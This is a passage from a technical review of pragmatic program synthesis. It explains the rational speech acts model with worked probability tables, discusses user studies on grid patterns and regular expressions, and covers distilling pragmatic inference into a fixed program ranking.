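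Using a more compact encoding and sets of examples of up to 15 bits, Telle and colleagues found that the examples almost always took fewer bits than the program they identified, the result that struck them most. They conclude that sending someone examples can be more efficient than sending the program. The comparison is somewhat biased towards examples, though, because it included a program only if a set of 15 bits or fewer could teach it, while the program itself could be any length.

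The savings also have a limit, because the learner and the examples together describe the program. If one ignores running time, the examples can therefore be shorter than the shortest program by at most about the length of the learner. For programs as short as these, that limit still allows large savings. Garcia-Piqueras and Hernández-Orallo (2021) explore the limit further in *Conditional Teaching Size*. Another complication is that many different programs can compute the same function. This redundancy strongly affects the search, and Ferri, Garigliotti and colleagues (2024) examine it in *When Redundancy Matters*.

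The P3 teacher runs the learner on every set of examples before choosing one, so its choice is based on the exact program the learner will return. A person using a synthesizer, for example in a spreadsheet, has to guess which program their examples will produce.

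## A synthesizer that reasons about why the user chose these examples

Users cannot try out every set of examples in advance, but they can still favour examples that rule out many wrong programs, and a synthesizer can take this into account by using the rational speech acts (RSA) model. Michael Frank and Noah Goodman introduced the model in 2012 to explain how people interpret language, and Pu and colleagues applied it to program synthesis. RSA replaces the usual yes-or-no check of whether a program fits the examples with a different value for P(examples | program), the probability that a helpful user who wanted the program would have given these examples.

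### Three steps from a table

The model starts from a table with programs on one axis and examples on the other. Vaithilingam and colleagues give a small table with four regular expressions and four strings. The pattern [01]+0+ matches strings of two or more digits that end in 0, and 1\*0+1\* matches strings with a single unbroken run of zeros.

| Pattern | 1100 | 0000 | 0010 | 0111 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
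| [01]+0+ | match | match | match | no |
| 1\*0+1\* | match | match | no | match |
| 0\*1+0\* | match | no | match | match |
| [01]\* | match | match | match | match |

The first step is the literal listener, a synthesizer that treats all consistent programs alike:

P_literal(program | examples) = 1 / (number of consistent programs)

Inconsistent programs get zero. Three patterns match 0010, so each of them gets 1/3. All four match 1100, so each gets 1/4.

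Next comes the pragmatic speaker, a modelled user who has a program in mind and favours examples that would lead the literal listener to it:

P_speaker(examples | program) ∝ P_literal(program | examples)

Here the probabilities for each program must add up to one across the examples, so the calculation divides each score by the total for its row of the table. A speaker who wants 0\*1+0\* can choose 1100, 0010 or 0111, which score 1/4, 1/3 and 1/3. The total is 11/12, so the speaker chooses 0010 with probability 0.36. A speaker who wants [01]\* has four strings to choose from and chooses 0010 with probability 0.27.

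The pragmatic listener then applies Bayes' rule to this speaker:

P_pragmatic(program | examples) ∝ P(program) × P_speaker(examples | program)

With no prior preference, a synthesizer given the string 0010 assigns a probability of 0.37 to each of the two narrower patterns that match it and 0.27 to [01]\*, which matches everything. It already favors the narrower patterns, although the user has given only a positive example.

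The size principle alone would do nearly as well here. If the user drew strings at random from those the pattern matches, the probabilities would be 0.36, 0.36 and 0.27. A case where the size principle has no effect shows more clearly what reasoning about the user's choice adds.

### The four-cell game, one mark at a time

Users often give several examples, and a speaker who compared whole sets of them would have a great many to consider. Vaithilingam and colleagues' synthesizer allows 2,047 strings, which make about 1.4 billion sets of three. Pu and colleagues avoid this with an incremental speaker, who chooses one example at a time. They build on earlier work in linguistics, including that of Cohn-Gordon, Goodman and Potts (2018), in *An Incremental Iterated Response Model of Pragmatics*, whose speaker chooses one word at a time. The probability of a sequence is the product of the probabilities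 of its steps:

P_speaker(first, second | program) = P(first | program) × P(second | program, first)

At each step, the speaker scores each available example by the probability that the literal listener would assign to the intended program after seeing that example and the earlier ones.

Suppose a speaker in the four-cell game marks cell 2 and then cell 3 as filled. The table shows the calculation for the four segments that fit.

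| Segment | Literal listener | Speaker marks cell 2 | Speaker then marks cell 3 | Product | Pragmatic listener |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cells 2 to 3 | 0.25 | 0.250 | 0.300 | 0.075 | 0.31 |
| Cells 1 to 3 | 0.25 | 0.222 | 0.300 | 0.067 | 0.28 |
| Cells 2 to 4 | 0.25 | 0.222 | 0.231 | 0.051 | 0.21 |
| Cells 1 to 4 | 0.25 | 0.200 | 0.231 | 0.046 | 0.19 |

For "cells 2 to 3", each of the four true marks leaves six segments possible, so the speaker is equally likely to start with any of them, and cell 2 has probability 0.250. For the whole row, marking cell 1 or cell 4 as filled is better than marking cell 2 or cell 3, because it leaves four possible segments instead of six. The scores for cells 1 to 4 are 1/4, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/4, and cell 2's share of the total is 0.200.

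Once cell 2 is filled, marking cell 3 as filled leaves four possible segments. If the speaker means "cells 2 to 3", they could instead mark cell 1 as empty, which leaves three, or cell 4 as empty, which leaves four. Cell 3's share is therefore 1/4 out of 1/3 + 1/4 + 1/4, or 0.300. If the segment includes cell 4, the speaker could have marked that cell as filled and left only two segments, so cell 3's share falls to 0.231. These figures assume that the speaker never repeats an example. If the speaker could mark cell 2 again, the 0.300 would drop to 0.250.

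Dividing each product by the total of all four gives the last column. The intuitive answer, "cells 2 to 3", narrowly comes first. A synthesizer that returns its most probable program would therefore always choose it, whereas a literal listener that broke ties at random would choose it one time in four. A prior that made "cells 1 to 3" more than 1.125 times as probable as "cells 2 to 3" would reverse the order.

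The size principle doesn't contribute to this lead, because every segment has exactly four true examples, one for each cell. A speaker choosing among them at random would make these two marks with probability 1/4 × 1/3, whichever of the four segments they meant. The pragmatic listener gains only because it accounts for what else the speaker could have marked.

The size principle would not have helped in Pu and colleagues' main test either, because each program there places a symbol in every square of a 7 × 7 grid and so has exactly 49 true examples.

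The order of the marks also affects the result. "Cells 1 to 3" ranks above "cells 2 to 4" only because the speaker marked cell 2 first, and reversing the order would swap their ranks. If the speaker had chosen both marks together, these two segments would each have a probability of 0.26, compared with 0.30 for "cells 2 to 3" and 0.18 for the whole row.

The order of the examples plausibly carries some information. *Pedagogical learning* (2017) reports that the strings people choose to teach regular expressions come in clusters and are not interchangeable, but that does not mean people follow this particular formula. The formula also leaves out the evidence in when the user stops. Cohn-Gordon and colleagues' speaker decides at each step whether to stop, while Pu and colleagues' listener infers nothing from the user stopping after two marks.

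### How strictly the speaker chooses

The general form of the speaker has two further terms, as Scontras, Tessler and Franke (2021) explain in *A practical introduction to the Rational Speech Act modeling framework*:

P_speaker(examples | program) ∝ exp(α × [ln P_literal(program | examples) − cost])

The cost stands for effort, so a ten-digit string could have a higher cost than a four-digit one because it takes longer to type. Without costs, the formula reduces to P_literal raised to the power α.

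The parameter α controls how strictly the speaker maximises informativeness. As *Probabilistic modeling of rational communication with conditionals* (2021) describes the two extremes, a speaker with α = 0 chooses at random among true statements, and one with infinite α chooses only the best. The speaker in the four-cell calculation above has α = 1. Other values give the pragmatic listener these probabilities after the same two marks:

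| α | Cells 2 to 3 | Cells 1 to 3 | Cells 2 to 4 | Cells 1 to 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.31 | 0.28 | 0.21 | 0.19 |
| 4 | 0.59 | 0.29 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| 10 | 0.94 | 0.06 | under 0.01 | under 0.01 |

A higher α makes the synthesizer more confident, but that confidence is justified only if real users choose examples that strictly. At the extreme, a perfectly strict speaker who has marked cell 2 would never mark cell 3 next, because each of the four segments has a better second example. For "cells 2 to 3", the better example is "cell 1: empty", which leaves three possible segments instead of four. A synthesizer that assumed such a speaker would therefore have no answer for these two marks, which people find easy to interpret.

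Scontras and colleagues say there is no independent reason to prefer a particular value of α, so researchers usually fit it to data. Most published models use values between 0 and 20.

### Teachers and learners who reason about each other

The RSA chain stops after one round, with a speaker who expects a literal listener. But a user who knows that the synthesizer is pragmatic might choose differently, and the synthesizer might then interpret the examples differently. Shafto, Goodman and Griffiths (2014), in *A rational account of pedagogical reasoning*, model a teacher and a learner who each take the other into account:

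P_teacher(examples | concept) ∝ P_learner(concept | examples)^α

P_learner(concept | examples) ∝ P(concept) × P_teacher(examples | concept)

Each formula depends on the other. One way to solve them is to start with a teacher who picks examples at random, work out what a learner would conclude, work out what a teacher would choose for that learner, and repeat until neither the learner's conclusions nor the teacher's choices change. There can be more than one solution, and the starting point determines which one the procedure reaches.

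In the four-cell game, further rounds change little. With α = 1 and both marks chosen together, the probability of "cells 2 to 3" is 0.30 after one round and about 0.35 once the process has settled. The two three-cell segments end up with about 0.25 each and the whole row with 0.15.

Extra rounds can even make communication worse. *A Rate-Distortion view of human pragmatic reasoning* (Zaslavsky, Hu and Levy, 2020) shows that each round improves a trade-off between being understood and choosing messages at random, with α setting the balance. The paper analyses a case with as many messages as meanings, where messages fit meanings to varying degrees and all take equal effort to send. In this case, repeated rounds lead towards perfect communication if α is above 1 and towards messages that convey nothing if α is below 1. Messages that are simply true or false of a meaning, as examples are of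 a program, always convey something, but a low α still leads to a worse result.

They also compared the model with data from an online game in which people worked out which object a clue referred to. The fit improved over the first few rounds of reasoning and then got worse. The best RSA fit used α = 0.9 and a single round, with a correlation of 0.98. This supports stopping early, at least in this small game.

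Shafto and colleagues tested their model, with α fixed at 1, in three experiments. In the first, 73 students played a game about rectangles on a board, and 18 of them began as teachers. The teachers saw a rectangle and chose two points, each labelled inside or outside, to help someone else find it. Adjusted for area, 87% of the inside points were in the corners of the rectangle, and 97% of the outside points were in the band nearest its edge. Both results match the model. Identifying a rectangle with certainty takes six points, two inside and four outside, but a learner who expects the teacher to choose corners can make a good guess from two.

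Learners who believed that a teacher had chosen two points inside a rectangle drew rectangles with the points in the corners, while learners who had picked the points themselves did not. However, the two groups had different points as well as different beliefs about them.

The second experiment avoids that problem. Twenty-eight people acted as teachers. They saw 27 cards, each with a line on it, and chose three to show someone else how long the lines tended to be. Nearly half chose one short, one medium and one long line, as the model predicts. Random draws would usually give three medium ones. Another 84 people then saw three lines and judged whether lines of other lengths belonged to the same category. Some saw lines chosen by a teacher and others saw lines drawn at random. Within each group, some were told that a teacher had picked the lines and the rest were told that the lines were random.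 People who thought a teacher had picked the lines accepted a narrower range of lengths, however the lines had actually been chosen. Strong sampling cannot explain this, because under both descriptions all the lines came from the category. The word-learning experiments could not separate the two explanations in this way.

In the third experiment, 86 students worked with systems of three variables in which turning one on could turn on others. Teachers chose two variables to turn on, or the same one twice, to show a learner which variables affected which. Their choices closely matched the model, with correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 for the three types of system, although each correlation covers only six possible choices.

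The evidence is stronger for teaching than for learning. Learners who had not already taught showed only two of the three effects the model predicts in the first experiment, and two of four in the third, while those who had taught beforehand showed all of them. Shafto and colleagues suggest that the reasoning is demanding, and that people who have already taught can remember which examples they would choose. The teaching results matter more for program synthesis, since the user chooses the examples and the computer does the inference. But the teachers in these experiments were instructed to help a learner, unlike someone filling in a spreadsheet.

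### What the model assumes about the user

The basic RSA model, which Pu and colleagues use, assumes that the speaker knows the intended program. But a user who wants "Mr" and a surname may not have decided what should happen to "Ludwig van Beethoven", in which case the examples cannot reveal it. Scontras and colleagues describe a more general model, in which the speaker is uncertain and chooses the message that brings the listener's beliefs closest to the speaker's.

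The speaker must also want to be understood and must give only true examples. Scontras and colleagues mention models of speakers with other aims, such as politeness. Lowering α relaxes the requirement that examples be informative but not the requirement that they be true, so one mistyped output still gives the intended program a probability of zero.

Some examples also come to mind more easily than others. In a spreadsheet, the top row is an obvious choice whatever the program. Scontras and colleagues suggest multiplying the speaker's score by a separate term for how easily an example comes to mind. This term does not depend on α, because a more careful speaker has no reason to prefer whatever comes to mind first.

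Perhaps the most demanding assumption is that the speaker and listener consider the same alternative programs and examples. Scontras and colleagues note that researchers have no agreed method for choosing these alternatives. The alternatives chosen can decide the outcome, as the three programs for "Richard Feynman" → "Mr Feynman" show. Suppose the speaker can pick Feynman, Wolfram or Dirac as the example. Wolfram or Dirac would single out whichever program the speaker wants, while Feynman fits all three. The speaker therefore picks Feynman with probability 1/7 whichever program they want, so the listener can't use that choice to tell the programs apart.

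Suppose the alternatives also include a fourth program, "Mr" followed by the second word, which gives the same outputs as the intended rule for all three names. No name can now identify the intended rule, so Feynman is not as poor a choice for it as before, and the speaker picks it with probability 1/5. A speaker who wanted the over-general rule could still identify it with Wolfram or Dirac, and would pick Feynman with probability only 1/9. Feynman now favours the intended rule over the over-general one by 1.8 to 1, only because the list of alternatives has changed.

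### Why exact inference needs a complete list

An ordinary synthesizer can stop as soon as it finds a program that fits the user's examples. A pragmatic listener must also count how many other programs fit them, and how many would have fit each of the other examples the user could have given. The exact calculation therefore needs a list of every program and every example.

If there are N programs and M possible examples, and the user gives k examples, then the direct method takes time proportional to

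N² × M × k²

For each program, the listener has to compute the probability that the speaker would give these examples. This requires scoring each of the M examples the speaker might have given, and each score requires a count over all N programs. The k² arises because the calculation repeats for each example given and has to take the earlier ones into account. Pu and colleagues' grid language has 17,976 programs and 343 possible examples, so a single example would take about 110 billion basic steps.

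Pu and colleagues reduce this by listing in advance the programs that fit each example and the true examples of each program. The speaker then has to score only a program's 49 true examples instead of all 343, and the listener can ignore programs that are already ruled out. To find the programs that fit several examples, the synthesizer intersects the lists for those examples and reuses partial results.

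Choosing examples one at a time also helps, although Cohn-Gordon and colleagues found that this does not always help with language. In their version, the meaning of an unfinished sentence depends on all the ways of finishing it, and counting them takes a lot of computation. Examples don't have this problem, because a synthesizer can check programs against an incomplete list just as it would against a complete one.

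Even so, the method suits only small languages. To keep their synthesizer responsive, Vaithilingam and colleagues generated 10,000 regular expressions and kept a random 350, along with all strings of up to ten digits. No set of examples could have given a user one of the discarded patterns, unless a pattern on the list matched the same strings. Vaduguru, Ellis and Pu (2022), in *Efficient Pragmatic Program Synthesis with Informative Specifications*, avoid some of the computation by reasoning about each part of a program separately, which makes the result approximate. A general-purpose language has infinitely many programs, so no one can write out the table that the exact method starts from.

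## Do people get their program across with fewer examples?

Two groups of researchers have tested the exact method on people, using languages small enough to list in full. In both studies, participants had to convey a given program with examples, once to a literal listener and once to a pragmatic one. Pu and colleagues used patterns on a grid, while Vaithilingam and colleagues used regular expressions.

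### Chickens and pigs on a grid

In Pu and colleagues' language, a program draws a pattern on a 7 × 7 grid. It places a box of chickens or pigs, which can be hollow or have one kind of animal around the outside and the other inside. Pebbles fill every other square. Another rule colours the animals, for instance in stripes or checks. Each example shows which of seven symbols belongs in one square.

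The researchers recruited 55 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for short paid tasks, and excluded seven who failed a quiz on the instructions. The other 48 worked with two "robots", a white one (the literal listener) and a blue one (the pragmatic listener), in random order. Each person tried to convey the same ten patterns to both. They placed one symbol at a time, and after each one the robot showed its best guess at the whole pattern. They could move on once the guess was right.

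On average, people used 2.8 fewer symbols with the pragmatic robot than with the literal one (95% interval 2.35 to 3.22). Pu and colleagues' regression implies averages of about 5.3 symbols with the pragmatic robot and 8.1 with the literal one, a reduction of about a third. In a survey afterwards, 77% said the pragmatic robot was easier, regardless of which one they had used first. *Generating Pragmatic Examples to Train Neural Program Synthesizers* (2023) points out that the method achieved this with neither training on examples from people nor an explicit prior over programs.

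People also improved with practice, possibly more with the pragmatic robot. According to the regression, the gap grew from 2.3 symbols on the first pattern to 3.2 on the tenth, but this difference in learning was not quite statistically significant. One reviewer for the machine-learning conference NeurIPS doubted that such a small effect could support Pu and colleagues' claim that users quickly adapt to a pragmatic synthesizer.

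The same reviewer asked whether every task had succeeded, but the published paper gives no success rate. With 48 people and ten patterns, each robot should have had 480 tasks, but Vaduguru and colleagues later had data from only 371 with the literal robot and 386 with the pragmatic one. If people gave up on hard patterns more often with the literal robot, the average number of symbols could understate the difference between the robots.

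### People compared with an ideal speaker

Pu and colleagues also compared their participants with simulated speakers, using averages for the ten patterns. They list the difference between people's performance with the literal robot and with the pragmatic one as significant, but the printed p-value of .3 is far from significant. It may be a misprint for .03, because another comparison in the list has a difference of 3.5 and a p-value of .004, and on that scale a difference of 2.8 would give about .03. Either way, the paired test behind the 2.8-symbol saving is better evidence because it compares each person's results with the two robots.

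When the simulated pragmatic speaker from the RSA model chose the symbols, the literal and pragmatic listeners did not differ significantly (p = .6). With only ten patterns, the test could easily have missed a real difference, but Vaduguru and colleagues also found that literal listeners performed well with this speaker on 1,000 random programs. This is probably because the speaker's examples rule out so many alternatives that a pragmatic listener has little left to infer. Pragmatic inference may therefore help most when the examples are well chosen but not ideal, as people's examples usually are.

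With the literal robot, people needed 3.5 more symbols than the simulated speaker. Pu and colleagues conclude that people intuitively expect a listener to be pragmatic and struggle when it is not. However, the simulated speaker calculates exactly how many of the 17,976 programs each symbol would leave possible. No person can do that, so people would probably have done worse than the simulated speaker whatever they expected of the robot.

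The survey comments that Pu and colleagues selected show more directly how people adapted. Several participants used pebbles to mark off the area outside the box for the literal robot, but with the pragmatic robot they could place symbols at opposite corners and let it infer the size. One person said the white robot "needed to have things spelled out more". The teachers in Shafto and colleagues' rectangle game also favoured corners, although no computer was interpreting their examples.

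### Regular expressions with and without negative examples

Vaithilingam and colleagues recruited 30 people, mostly graduate students, 17 of whom had less than a year's experience with regular expressions. For each task, the computer picked an expression at random from its list of 350 and displayed it with an explanation of its parts. Half the participants could give only positive examples, which are strings the expression matches. The other half could also give negative examples, which are strings it does not match.

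Each participant had to convey four expressions to both synthesizers, without knowing which one was pragmatic. The synthesizer updated its guess whenever the participant added or removed a string. In total, there were 120 tasks with each synthesizer.

| | Pragmatic | Literal |
|---|---|---|
| Successful tasks, positive examples only | 57 of 60 | 29 of 60 |
| Successful tasks, positive and negative examples | 59 of 60 | 58 of 60 |
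| Median number of examples per task, both groups | 2 | 5 |
| Mean number of examples per task, both groups | 3.14 | 5.46 |

The paper's abstract gives the literal synthesizer's success rate with positive examples as 51%, but it succeeded on 29 of 60 tasks, which is 48%. The 51% may be the failure rate, since 31 tasks failed. The reduction in the number of examples people used is also inconsistent: it is 57% in the abstract, 44% in the introduction, and 42% when calculated from the means in the table.

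The literal synthesizer did badly with positive examples because they cannot rule out a broader expression. For example, the expression 0{2} matches only the string 00. Once a user has typed 00, there are no more positive examples to give, and the literal synthesizer picks at random among all the expressions that match it. When it did find a narrower expression from positive examples, it was therefore partly by luck. In 23% of its positive-only tasks, participants gave every possible positive example and still failed.

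Negative examples solve this problem. People who could give both positive and negative examples nearly always succeeded with either synthesizer, but they still needed significantly fewer examples with the pragmatic one.

People who could give both positive and negative examples preferred positive ones. They gave 2.33 positive examples for every negative one, and 4.9 with the pragmatic synthesizer. Their first three examples were all positive in 80% of tasks with the pragmatic synthesizer and 48% with the literal one. Several participants found negative examples harder to think of. One said the pragmatic synthesizer usually needed only the most clear-cut positive examples, while the literal one needed many negative ones.

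Five participants blamed their own examples when the literal synthesizer failed, and one asked, "Am I doing something wrong?" All five conveyed the same expression successfully to the pragmatic synthesizer. Six people wanted to repeat an example when the literal synthesizer kept failing, in one case to emphasise it, although repetition has no effect on a synthesizer that only checks for consistency. At the end, 26 of the 30 participants preferred the pragmatic synthesizer, and on average people rated it less frustrating and less mentally demanding.

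### A stronger opponent

In both studies, the literal listener chose at random among the consistent programs. Most practical synthesizers do better because they rank the programs first. Vaithilingam and colleagues considered the usual ranking, which prefers the shortest program, but used random choice because the ranking would always have returned [01]\* with positive examples.

The size principle, which favours narrow expressions, would have been a stronger baseline. In the small table of four expressions and four strings, it gave almost the same probabilities as the pragmatic listener. Much of the success with positive examples could come from favouring narrow expressions, without any reasoning about what else the user could have typed. No synthesizer in the study used the size principle alone, so the results cannot show how much that reasoning added.

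The grid study does not have this problem, because the size principle treats all its patterns alike. But a sensible prior might still have matched the pragmatic listener. Pu and colleagues added a comparison with a prior over reasonable programs after a reviewer called the literal listener a weak baseline and asked for one.

Pu and colleagues made a prior by hand that was meant to favor first patterns with fewer animals, then patterns with fewer kinds of animal. But the formula in the paper gives higher scores to patterns with more animals, so it is unclear which prior they tested. The pragmatic listener needed an average of 3.34 examples and the listener with the prior needed 3.8, each with a standard deviation of about 1.1.

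The examples in this comparison came from the simulated pragmatic speaker, not from people. This favours the pragmatic listener, whose calculation assumes exactly this speaker. Its lead of less than half an example could disappear with examples from real users.

### Assigned programs from a short list

The participants also had an easier job than most people who use a synthesizer, because they knew exactly which program they wanted and it was always on the synthesizer's list. In the regular expression study, the computer drew each target at random from that list, so the correct prior gave every expression the same probability. Real users want some programs far more often than others, and may want one that the synthesizer cannot produce.

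A short list can also make examples look more informative than they are. Suppose a user wants 1\*0{1}, which matches any number of ones, including none, followed by a single zero. The similar expression 1+0{1} requires at least one 1, so the user has to give the string 0 to tell them apart. But if 1+0{1} is not among the 350 expressions that Vaithilingam and colleagues kept, the user could succeed without giving that string. This helps both synthesizers, and it is hard to say how a longer list would change the difference between them.

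The grid study had a longer list, but Pu and colleagues merged all programs that draw the same pattern. A reviewer observed that the structure of the programs therefore plays no part, and the task amounts to picking one picture from a very large set. Such a task cannot show how well the synthesizer would choose between programs that agree on one grid but differ on a larger one. For a spreadsheet user, the equivalent would be programs that agree on the current column but differ on next month's data.

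### What feedback contributes

Participants in both studies saw the synthesizer's guess after every example, so they could correct its mistakes. One participant in Vaithilingam and colleagues' study described starting with positive examples and then, if the guess was close, using negative ones to reach the exact expression. The pragmatic speaker in the RSA model does not take these guesses into account. The studies therefore show that the speaker model is good enough to help people who can see and correct the guesses, but not that it describes how people choose examples.

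People could also tell from the feedback when to stop. In the grid study, they could compare all 49 squares of the guess with the target, and in the other study they could compare the two expressions. A spreadsheet user has no finished answer to compare with, and might accept a program that looks right on the first few rows but is wrong further down.

Results for one synthesizer may not carry over to another either. Vaduguru and colleagues tested their faster, approximate pragmatic synthesizer on examples from the grid study. It did as well as the exact version on the simulated speaker's examples, but worse on people's examples. They suspect an "interaction gap", meaning that the participants had adapted to the exact synthesizer while using it but had no chance to adapt to the approximate one.

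Both studies support the claim that people who can see a synthesizer's guesses need fewer examples if the synthesizer is pragmatic, at least compared with one that picks at random. A separate claim is that a pragmatic synthesizer is more likely to find the intended program from a fixed set of examples that someone wrote without feedback. To test this, researchers would need to collect the examples first, give the same ones to each synthesizer and compare the resulting programs on new inputs.

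Neither study did this, although four participants in the regular expression study worked almost without feedback, typing as many positive examples as they could without looking at the guesses.

One of Pu and colleagues' reviewers suggested part of such a test. The reviewer thought the literal synthesizer might simply be worse at predicting patterns, and proposed giving it the examples people had written for the pragmatic one. In their 2024 paper, Pu and colleagues replayed the examples from both studies, and the pragmatic synthesizers did better even with examples written for the literal ones, so people adapting to the pragmatic synthesizer cannot explain the whole difference. But the people who wrote those examples were still watching a synthesizer's guesses, and chose many of their later examples after seeing what it had got wrong.

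## When modelling the user amounts to a fixed ranking of programs

The tests on people did not settle whether a good prior could replace reasoning about the user. It can when the user gives only one example. Pu and colleagues proved in 2024 that, in this case, one fixed ranking of programs orders the consistent ones exactly as the pragmatic listener does, whichever example the user gives. When the user gives several examples one at a time, the listener's order can depend on the examples, but a fixed ranking often comes close to it and is much faster to use.

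### The proof for a single example

The proof needs a table that records whether each program fits each example. Pu and colleagues use one with four strings and four regular expressions. The pattern 0{1} matches only the string 0, and 0+1{1} matches one or more zeros followed by a single 1. The pattern 0{2}1+ matches two zeros followed by at least one 1, and 0+1\* matches one or more zeros followed by any number of ones, including none.

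| String | 0{1} | 0+1{1} | 0{2}1+ | 0+1\* | Number of patterns that match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 01 | no | match | no | match | 2 |
| 0 | match | no | no | match | 2 |
| 001 | no | match | match | match | 3 |
| 00 | no | no | no | match | 1 |

The argument has four steps:

1. Given a string, the literal listener assigns each matching pattern a probability of 1 divided by the number of patterns that match. This value depends only on the string. For 001, it is 1/3 for all three patterns.
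2. The pragmatic speaker takes a pattern and adds up these values over all the strings it matches. The total depends only on the pattern. For 0+1{1}, which matches 01 and 001, it is 1/2 + 1/3, or 5/6.
3. The probability that the speaker picks a string is the string's value divided by the pattern's total. It is therefore one number that belongs to the string times another that belongs to the pattern.
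4. The pragmatic listener compares patterns for the one string the user gave. The string's number is the same for every matching pattern, so it cancels. Only the pattern's own number is left.

Each program therefore has a score that anyone could work out before the user types anything:

score(program) = 1 / (sum, over the program's true examples, of 1 / number of programs that fit the example)

The scores here are 3 for 0{2}1+, 2 for 0{1}, 1.2 for 0+1{1} and 0.43 for 0+1\*. If the user gives 01, the listener assigns 0+1{1} 2.8 times the probability of 0+1\*. The ratio is the same if the user gives 001, although 0{2}1+ is then more probable than both.

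A literal listener whose prior is proportional to these scores gives every program the same probability, not just the same rank, as a pragmatic listener with no prior. For a single example, then, reasoning about the user is equivalent to having a particular prior.

An ordinary prior over programs multiplies each program's score. Extra rounds of speaker and listener, a stricter speaker, or a penalty for long examples only add factors that depend on either the example or the program, but not both. These additions can change the ranking, but it remains the same for every example. The ranking is fixed only because the table is yes-or-no. If examples fitted programs to varying degrees, as words fit meanings, the degree would depend on both the example and the program and would not cancel.

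Pu and colleagues also checked the result on 10,000 random tables, running a chain of 100 listeners on each, and found a ranking every time. In a separate simulation, more than 80% of the pairs of programs whose order eventually settled were already in that order with the first pragmatic listener. They suggest this may be why people seem to stop after a few rounds of such reasoning, since further rounds would seldom change the answer.

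### What kind of prior this is

A program scores highly if it has few true examples, or if its true examples also fit many other programs. The preference for programs with few true examples is close to the size principle. If every example fitted the same number of programs, a program's score would be inversely proportional to its number of true examples. Muggleton's rule for learning from one example, which adds the program's size to the logarithm of its generality, is also a fixed ranking. His result corresponds to a speaker who picks true examples at random, and Pu and colleagues describe their theorem as a generalisation of it.

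The second tendency, which comes from reasoning about a helpful speaker, is to favour programs that no example can single out when the given example is ambiguous. This is why "Richard Feynman" → "Mr Feynman" favoured the intended rule once the list also contained its twin, "Mr" plus the second word. The intended rule then scores 0.8, while the over-general rule and the lookup-table program score 0.44 each. A synthesizer with these scores as its prior would also rank the lookup table below the intended rule without considering the user, even though the user's choice of Feynman had seemed to be evidence against the lookup table.

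Experiments with single examples therefore cannot show that reasoning about the user was necessary. If a pragmatic synthesizer does well in one, a literal synthesizer with the right prior would have done equally well.

Singh and Gulwani learned their ranking from data about spreadsheet tasks, so it reflects which programs people tend to want. Pu and colleagues' ranking is an unusual prior because it comes from the table alone and reflects how hard each program is to convey. If the user didn't choose the example, for instance because it is just the top row of a column, it is still reasonable to prefer programs that people often want, but there is no longer a reason to favour programs that are hard to convey.

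### Why the order of examples can reverse the ranking

In the four-cell game, "cells 1 to 3" and "cells 2 to 4" are mirror images with the same score, 1.33. So a listener who sees only that cell 2 is filled considers them equally likely until the second mark distinguishes them.

If the speaker marks cell 2 and then cell 3 as filled, the listener prefers "cells 1 to 3" by 1.3 to 1, because a speaker who meant "cells 2 to 4" would have done much better to mark cell 4 second.

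If the speaker marks cell 3 first and then cell 2, the listener's preference reverses. A speaker who meant "cells 1 to 3" would now have passed up a better mark, cell 1, so the listener prefers "cells 2 to 4" by 1.3 to 1. A fixed ranking has to put one segment above the other or tie them, so it can't match the listener's preference for both orders.

The conflict arises because the modelled speaker chooses one mark at a time. The first mark removes some segments from the table, and the speaker chooses the second from the smaller table that remains. Different first marks leave different tables, each with its own ranking. Having several examples is not enough to cause the conflict. If the speaker chose both marks together, each pair would count as one large example that a segment either fits or doesn't, and the proof would work as before.

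Pu and colleagues call such conflicts cycles. Any fixed ranking must do worse as the number of cycles grows, and predicting that number from the table remains an open problem. The conflict does little harm in the four-cell game because "Cells 2 to 3" comes first in either order, so a synthesizer that returned only its top guess could use a fixed ranking and still give the listener's answer to these marks.

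### Distilling the listener into one ranking

Pu and colleagues therefore looked for the fixed ranking that agrees most often with the pragmatic listener. They first simulated a conversation for each program in the language, in which the pragmatic speaker picked the best first example, then the best second one, and so on. After each example, the exact listener ranked the programs that were still consistent, and they stored each ranking.

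Either of two methods then combines the stored rankings. One starts with all the programs in random order. It repeatedly picks two programs from a stored ranking and swaps them in the overall order if that order contradicts the ranking. Because of cycles among the rankings, the swapping never stops completely, so the method ends when the rate of swaps levels off. The other method trains small neural networks to score programs so that the preferred program in each stored pair tends to score higher.

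All of this happens before anyone uses the synthesizer. When a user gives examples, a fast ordinary synthesizer finds programs that fit them, and the stored ranking sorts those programs. This takes about as long as literal synthesis and is over 100 times faster than the exact pragmatic calculation.

The speed made it possible to run a user study with a longer list. Eight participants from the researchers' institution each tried to convey four regular expressions from a list of 3,500, ten times as many as in Vaithilingam and colleagues' study. They gave strings one at a time and saw the synthesizer's best guess after each. The ranking-based synthesizer found the right expression in 93.75% of tasks (30 of 32), and the literal one in 65.63% (21 of 32). The exact pragmatic listener was too slow to include. The study also didn't test any other ranking for comparison, such as one based on the size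 principle. Such a comparison matters more here than in the earlier studies, because the ranking-based synthesizer is just a literal synthesizer with a prior.

Replaying the examples from the two earlier user studies gives a better idea of how much the ranking loses. A replay counted as a success if the synthesizer guessed the target after any of the examples.

| Examples replayed | Literal | Ranking by swaps | Ranking by neural scores | Exact pragmatic |
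|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid patterns, written for the literal listener | 63.78% | 71.65% | 78.34% | 74.80% |
| Grid patterns, written for the pragmatic listener | 15.46% | 49.82% | 86.94% | 91.75% |
| Regular expressions, written for the literal listener | 28.33% | 81.67% | 35.00% | 88.33% |
| Regular expressions, written for the pragmatic listener | 13.33% | 68.33% | 28.33% | 81.67% |

In each domain, one of the two rankings comes close to the exact listener and the other does much worse, but the better ranking is different in each. For regular expressions, the neural scores barely improve on the literal listener. Pu and colleagues attribute this to the amount of training data, since there are only 350 regular expressions to learn from, compared with 17,976 programs in the grid language. A good fixed ranking therefore exists in both domains, but someone building a synthesizer for a new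 language would still have to find out which method produces it.

Part of the gap between 91.75% and 15.46% on the grid comes from how the sessions ended. People stopped as soon as the pragmatic listener guessed correctly, so the literal listener received only as many examples as the pragmatic one had needed, and might have succeeded with a few more. Pu and colleagues add that examples written for the literal listener rule out so many programs that the choice of ranking matters less, whereas people talking to the pragmatic listener came to rely on which programs it favoured.

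A synthesizer can therefore get most of the benefit in these two domains without reasoning about the user when it receives the examples. It can instead use a fixed ranking of programs, produced by doing that reasoning once in advance. Pu and colleagues speculate that people might do something similar, learning over time which interpretations usually prevail.

Distillation does not solve the problem of large languages, though, because the simulated conversations still have to come from the slow, exact method, which needs a complete list of programs.

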